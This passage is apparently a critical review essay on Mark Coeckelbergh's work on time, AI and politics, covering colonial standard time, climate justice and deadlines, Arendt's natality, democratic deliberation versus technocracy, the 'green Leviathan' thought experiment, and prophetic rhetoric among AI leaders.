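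Nobody in this arrangement lives at the pace of the carbon cycle, or at anyone else's. It resembles the clock Bastian recommends, which can coordinate beings whose actions and loyalties conflict, without the promise of "a new synchrony". Because Coeckelbergh also describes a multitemporal world, this looser coordination suits his book better than the more uniform time that his phrase "common time" could suggest.

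### Who sets the common time

Powerful people can impose a common time on everyone else. When the colonial government introduced Indian Standard Time in 1906, 39 minutes ahead of Bombay's own time, mill workers protested, and parts of the city stayed on Bombay time until the 1950s. Yet independent India kept the standard, which railways and telegraph offices had found useful. So even if a common time is useful to the people it was imposed on, that doesn't show it was introduced fairly.

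Coeckelbergh hopes to gain insights about time from other cultures, but the same history complicates this. Different calendars show how differently people can arrange time. Bastian notes that weeks have lasted anywhere from three to ten days, and that one source of the week is the cycle of market days. But Ssorin-Chaikov (2025), in *Time*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of time, writes that cultural versions of time also "come into conflict, and colonise each other". Portanova, in *Whose Time Is It?*, describes linear time as a Western construction since the Enlightenment and connects it with the colonization of other cultures' sense of time. A European philosopher may learn a great deal from another culture's idea of time without giving its members any say over the timetables they have to follow.

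Peloušek reports no reply to this objection. Coeckelbergh's use of biopower suggests that he knows the danger, but a critic who can recognise power over time still needs a standard for judging when its use is fair. Anand and Coeckelbergh (2026) come closer to one in a later paper, *AI, climate change and justice*, which uses India as a case study. They examine the environmental impact of AI, including the electricity and water that data centres use and the mining of minerals for hardware. They argue that efficiency figures are not enough to assess this impact, and they distinguish distributional justice, which concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits, from procedural justice, which concerns who takes part in the decisions.

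Their subject is AI's footprint, but both dimensions also apply to timetables. India has promised net zero by 2070, while many rich countries have chosen 2050. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but has caused a much smaller share of past emissions. A fair common time may therefore need different deadlines, because a single date would place a heavier burden on people who have contributed less to the problem.

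Timing also affects how heavy a local burden is. A data centre may use a modest share of a district's water over a year but take it in the dry months, when farmers need it most. Annual averages don't show this, but farmers could point it out if they had a say in the decision. They may not even have a say in how their own risks are described. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the New Colonialism of Climate Data* argues that standardised systems take the power to define climate vulnerability away from the people most affected. A farmer then receives a forecast of her future that leaves out what she knows about her fields, much like the people in *Time Machines* who can tell their stories only after a system has judged them.

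### From the dinner table to the planet

Another difficulty is scale. A focal occasion involves a few people around a table, while a limit on global emissions concerns more than eight billion, most of whom will never meet. Shared dinners can't produce a climate treaty, but they may help indirectly, since people who already do things together find it easier to trust each other when they have to give something up. The volunteers who record nesting dates reach a larger scale, because each of them acts locally and their combined records cover a much wider area. However, recording earlier springs does not in itself reduce emissions.

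Coeckelbergh continued to work on co-existence in *Searching for the Good Life* (Coeckelbergh and Reader, 2023), whose subtitle adds the theme of conviviality. But conviviality is easiest among people who want each other's company, and climate politics includes many who don't. In Noema's *The Politics Of Planetary Time*, the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe asks whether it is possible "to build anything in common" amid such conflict, and how people can live with positions they will never reconcile.

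According to Peloušek, the book ends with a call for new beginnings, inspired by Hannah Arendt, in which anthropological work and technology have a role. Arendt (1906–1975) argued in *The Human Condition* that each person born can start something nobody expected. She called this capacity natality, and thought that people exercise it when they act and speak among others. The idea is a fitting answer to the book's opening fear of the future, and to systems that treat people according to old data, because neither forecasts nor records settle what people will do if they can begin something new.

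Arendt also saw the disadvantages of this freedom, since nobody can undo an action or know in advance where it will lead. She thought forgiveness helps with the first problem and promises with the second, because people who bind themselves to each other make a small part of the future reliable. Peloušek doesn't mention promises, but they would connect Arendt to common time more directly than beginnings do. A net-zero law, for example, is a promise that lets people who live at different paces plan together for the same future.

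The promise is unusual, though, because many of the people who have to keep it did not make it. A child born in the invented country in 2027 will be 23 at the deadline. More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted in the year of her birth will still be in the air, whatever she decides to do. She may also want to change the terms of the law. Arendt's emphasis on new beginnings gives her grounds to do so, but the law works only if later parliaments keep to it.

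## What the politics of time means for democracy

Coeckelbergh's book apparently gives little space to democratic questions, such as whether later parliaments may change a net-zero law. Peloušek's account of its politics of time includes biopower, non-humans and new beginnings, but no theory of elections, parliaments or courts. The publisher's description is about how people should co-exist and doesn't mention democracy either. Co-existence is a broader idea than democracy, since people can also live together peacefully under a ruler who sets all their deadlines.

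Coeckelbergh (2022) argued in a separate paper, *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, that AI endangers democracy because it can weaken citizens' epistemic agency, meaning their control over how they form and revise their beliefs. For instance, someone who sees only posts she agrees with has little reason to change her mind.

### From time to democracy

An argument that leads from time to democracy has to draw on several of his works:

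1. Democratic decisions need time for judgement. Coeckelbergh asked for such time in *Time Machines*, as part of his proposals for AI in general. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, adds a reason specific to democracy: citizens who deliberate have to listen to each other and be willing to revise their views.
2. Democratic decisions also need a future that is still open. Coeckelbergh warned in *Time Machines* that AI may close it off, and according to Peloušek he ends the book with a call for new beginnings.
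3. AI can speed decisions up. Coeckelbergh described in *Technoperformances* how devices set a pace for their users, but the worry that democracy is too slow for a fast society owes more to the sociologist Hartmut Rosa.
4. AI can tie decisions to past data, as Coeckelbergh argued in *Time Machines*.
5. Whoever controls these systems therefore gains power over what citizens can still decide. This is an inference from the other four steps. The part of the book that comes closest to it is Coeckelbergh's use of biopower.

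Suppose a town council asks residents about a flood plan and receives 8,000 replies. An official spending five minutes on each would need about four months to read them. A language model sorts them in an hour, using categories from earlier consultations, such as parking, noise and cost. In 300 of the replies, residents write that insurers have stopped covering their homes. The earlier consultations had no category for this, so the model files these replies under "cost" and the councillors never discuss them.

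The old categories caused the harm, though perhaps nobody intended it. The speed itself was harmless, and it gave the council four extra months, which it could use for public hearings or give up by voting sooner. This qualifies the conclusion about power, because a system can narrow a decision without anyone gaining from it. It gives someone power when that person can set the categories and the residents can neither see nor change them.

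The demand for an open future also needs refining, because democracies close off options all the time. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on time and democracy, Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026) contrast two families of theory. In one, democracy thrives on uncertainty and an unsettled future. In the other, which includes the work of Jürgen Habermas, deliberation and law narrow the range of possible futures so that people know what to expect. Both have merit, since a farmer can't plan if every new parliament restarts climate policy from nothing. It therefore makes sense to call a future open when citizens can find out who decided what and can reverse the decision without excessive hardship. By that measure, a climate law that a majority can repeal leaves the future more open than a scoring system that hardly anyone knows about.

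### Time in democratic theory

Barbehön and Gebhardt observe that democratic theorists constantly use ideas about time but seldom examine them. They propose examining them along three dimensions. The first is the assumptions about time within theories of democracy. Nils Riecken, a contributor to the issue, criticises Habermas's demand that religious citizens translate their beliefs into secular language, because it presents the secular West as a stage that everyone else has yet to reach. The second is the temporal side of political concepts, such as Arendt's natality. The third is how ideas of time affect democratic practices and how those practices produce time.

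Coeckelbergh's book fits best with the study of practices, since technoperformance describes how people and devices create time together. However, Peloušek describes practices of digital life in general and does not mention voting or deliberation. The book's call for new beginnings is also relevant to the study of concepts. Coeckelbergh's interest in other cultures could also support criticism like Riecken's, but Peloušek reports no discussion of what particular theories of democracy assume about time.

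Process philosophy does offer democratic theorists a concept they lack, Bergson's duration. Barbehön and Gebhardt complain that research on acceleration usually equates time with clock time, and Rosa himself defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. By the clock, a parliament that spends thirty days on a bill takes three times as long as one that spends ten, but this doesn't show whether its members heard witnesses and changed their minds or left the bill untouched. Duration captures this difference. Defenders of slow democracy need the concept because delay alone doesn't improve a decision.

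### Climate urgency and slow deliberation

The demand for time is hardest to meet with climate change. In *Climate change and the political pathways of AI*, Coeckelbergh and Sætra (2023) discuss climate change as a dilemma between technocracy, or rule by experts, and democracy. Experts might act in time but without citizens' consent, and waiting for that consent might take too long.

Coeckelbergh and Sætra analyse the dilemma using the concept of critical junctures, political scientists' term for short periods in which a choice has unusually lasting effects because investments, institutions and habits grow up around it and make it hard to reverse. They then identify two political pathways of AI and examine the assumptions behind each. Judging by the dilemma in the paper's subtitle, one pathway leads towards government by experts and their systems, and the other towards a democracy that uses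 AI for its own purposes. If adopting AI is a critical juncture, a government that temporarily hands climate decisions to an AI system may find a few years later that it no longer employs anyone who could make them.

France provides some of the best evidence for fast expert action. In March 1974, after the oil shock, Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge programme of nuclear reactors without a debate in parliament. By the end of the 1980s, nuclear plants supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. The government wanted to replace oil, not to protect the climate, but French electricity has had low carbon emissions ever since. A long public debate might have led to fewer reactors and more coal. However, the planners overestimated demand, and France ended the 1980s with more reactors than it needed.

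France also shows what can happen when a government acts without enough support. In late 2018, the "yellow vest" protests forced the government to drop a planned fuel tax rise. The following year it brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens, who took about nine months to propose climate measures.

The emissions added by delay and by reversal can be roughly compared using the same invented country, which emits 100 million tonnes a year and would emit 1,200 million in total if it cut evenly from the start of 2027 to zero at the end of 2050. If it spends all of 2027 deliberating and then cuts evenly to meet the same deadline, the total rises by 50 million. If it acts at once, but angry voters elect a government that freezes emissions for the second four-year term before even cuts to the same deadline resume, the total rises by 167 million. On these figures, a year of deliberation lowers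 expected emissions if it makes such a reversal more than about 30 percentage points less likely.

Nobody knows whether deliberation has such a large effect, and the French government later weakened many of the citizens' proposals. On these figures, each further year of talk also adds another 50 million tonnes, so the experts have reason to be impatient and deliberation needs an end date.

Barbehön and Gebhardt cite the political theorist Jonathan White, who holds that democracy works properly only "in the long run" and is hard to reconcile with talk of last chances. People accept losing an election partly because they can win the next one. If they believe that this one decides everything, they have a reason to reject the result. The physics of carbon dioxide partly supports White, since every tonne adds to warming and cuts never become pointless. But a later majority can't undo some losses,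 such as the melting of an ice sheet, on any timescale that matters to voters.

The dilemma doesn't apply to every climate decision, because many don't need a debate each time. Grid operators, for example, have to match supply and demand within seconds, too quickly for a vote. In an interview reported in *AI development must be guided by global unity and ethics*, Coeckelbergh said AI can help with climate change but humans must keep control of the decisions. This principle is easier to apply to aims than to operations. Citizens can decide which buildings should lose power last in a shortage and let software carry out the switching. Britain divides the work similarly when it sets carbon budgets. An expert committee recommends each figure, and parliament votes on it.

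However, a final vote is not enough if some options never reach it. In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) warn that AI may narrow the range of climate policies that governments consider and the range of experts and members of the public who contribute. For example, a model that compares policies by cost will tend to favour those with a long record of prices. Parliament may then choose freely between three kinds of carbon tax without hearing about a proposal that works differently.

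### Freedom and the green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh had already examined the authoritarian solution in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people should escape violence and insecurity by submitting to a sovereign. In Coeckelbergh's scenario, AI governs the Earth because humans would otherwise ruin the climate. He compares this ruler to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who holds that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it.

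Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, calls the scenario science fiction but uses it to show a real conflict between respecting freedom and stopping climate change. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference, and positive freedom, being one's own master. A ban on petrol cars restricts negative freedom. A nudge, such as making the vegetarian dish easier to choose, leaves every option available but bypasses people's judgement. Leaving everyone alone would not stop climate change, and Coeckelbergh concedes that "a combination of coercion and nudging seems needed."

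Democratic debate takes time, so a ban can be better for democracy than a nudge, even though it restricts people more. Parliament debates a ban, newspapers report it, and drivers who dislike it know whom to vote against. A nudge works at the moment of choice, often before the person has noticed it, so there may never be a time when anyone argues about it. A nudge in a canteen comes closer to allowing that debate if a council votes on it openly and puts up a sign to tell people about it.

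Coeckelbergh seeks an alternative to both laissez-faire and authoritarian rule by rethinking freedom. Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he defines freedom in terms of capabilities, or what people are actually able to do and be. Drawing on Marx, he asks who profits from climate change and who suffers from it, and imagines that a "climate proletariat" might rebel. He also wants citizens to take part in making a common world that includes non-humans.

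The idea of capabilities improves the account of what a climate policy should protect. When a government closes a coal mine, for example, it owes the miners a real chance to earn a living, not just a formal right to look for work. But the idea doesn't determine whether the mine should close in 2030 or 2040, or who should choose the date. Participation bears more directly on those questions. Coeckelbergh asks how democracy could be possible on a global scale, but he gives no design for it.

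### Truth that comes from the past

In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It*, Coeckelbergh (2024) argues more broadly that AI, as currently developed and used, helps totalitarian regimes and undermines principles on which liberal democracies rest, such as freedom and equality. His remedies include new political institutions and a renewal of education. In a paper on the common good from the same year, Coeckelbergh (2024) criticises a "democracy deficit" in the governance of AI, where policymakers tend to deny that the issue is political and take a technocratic shortcut. This shortcut saves time by skipping the debate about what the common good is.

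Time is central again in Coeckelbergh's 2025 paper on language models. Most of the risks he lists are familiar, such as false statements, manipulation and indifference to truth. The unusual one is "epistemic anachronism", a term he takes from John Wihbey. It means that a model's output may be true but belong to the past, because the model learned from old texts and, increasingly, from the output of other models. Democracies need to pick up new signals from citizens, and a system that repeats old ones makes this harder.

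The worry that models are out of date has weakened, since many can now search the web and read this morning's news. Wihbey's point about tacit knowledge and preferences that people have not yet revealed is stronger, because a search finds only what somebody has written down. A woman might come to a public meeting to oppose a wind farm and realise, after two hours of discussion, that she would accept it if the village owned a share. A model could not have learned this from any earlier text, because she formed the preference at the meeting. Opinion polls have the same limitation. The problem becomes serious when a council uses a model's summary of public opinion in place of the meeting, but is much less serious when it uses the summary to prepare for one.

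Coeckelbergh also draws on the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who argues that democratic decisions always involve incomplete knowledge, while AI can make that knowledge seem complete. Citizens who believe that the answer already exists have little reason to debate it.

### Prophets of AI

People can also treat the future as settled because someone with authority has described it. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that leading figures in AI speak like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible when they claim to see what is coming, warn of destruction and offer a way to be saved. Most of these figures are secular and don't intend the resemblance. The pattern influences their audience through what the memory scholar Astrid Erll calls implicit collective memory, which shapes a culture without anyone noticing. Lagerkvist and colleagues conclude that the AI industry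 builds its power on this pattern at a time when many people are looking for guidance.

Some of the evidence fits this well. In 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "We can cure all human diseases" in a Twitter post about the next hundred years. In May 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while his company went on building the technology. Lagerkvist and colleagues suggest that such stories attract investment rather than deter it, though they give no figures.

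Bareis and Ackerl provide some support, arguing that the story of catastrophic AI already influences policy and locks in political choices. In September 2023, for example, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in her annual speech.

The argument about power is less convincing for Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Lagerkvist and colleagues also count among the prophets. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building more powerful systems. Their warnings may bring them attention but hardly help the industry make money. Lagerkvist and colleagues also looked for texts that combine AI with the apocalypse, so their examples can't show how common the prophetic tone is.

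Even a forecast that serves its speaker may be true. The speaker's interest is a good reason to check the forecast, but it isn't evidence for or against it. In the same year as his post about disease, Altman told the investor Reid Hoffman that experts were wrong to think language models would never add to scientific knowledge. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because his company sold access to such models, but he was right. In December 2023, *Nature* published a result from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with an automatic checker. FunSearch had found a larger "cap set" (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any that mathematicians knew.

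Lagerkvist and colleagues end with the biblical tests for false prophets, one of which is that their predictions fail. They conclude that we will know true AI prophets only once their predictions come true or fail. This test doesn't work for warnings because a warning, like a police forecast, can lead people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people change their ways, and God spares the city. Waiting to see whether a warning of extinction comes true is also useless, since nobody would be left to learn from it if it did. Citizens have to judge such forecasts beforehand, by the evidence and reasoning behind them.

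The democratic response to a forecast should also depend on how much the forecaster controls the outcome. A climate scientist who predicts two degrees of warming doesn't produce most of the emissions herself, but the head of an AI company who predicts superintelligence is partly announcing what he intends to build. *Creating certainty where there is none* makes the related point that public talk of AI often rests on assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. A parliament that hears "this will happen in five years" can ask whether the forecast is sound, and if the speaker is building the system, it can also ask whether to let him.
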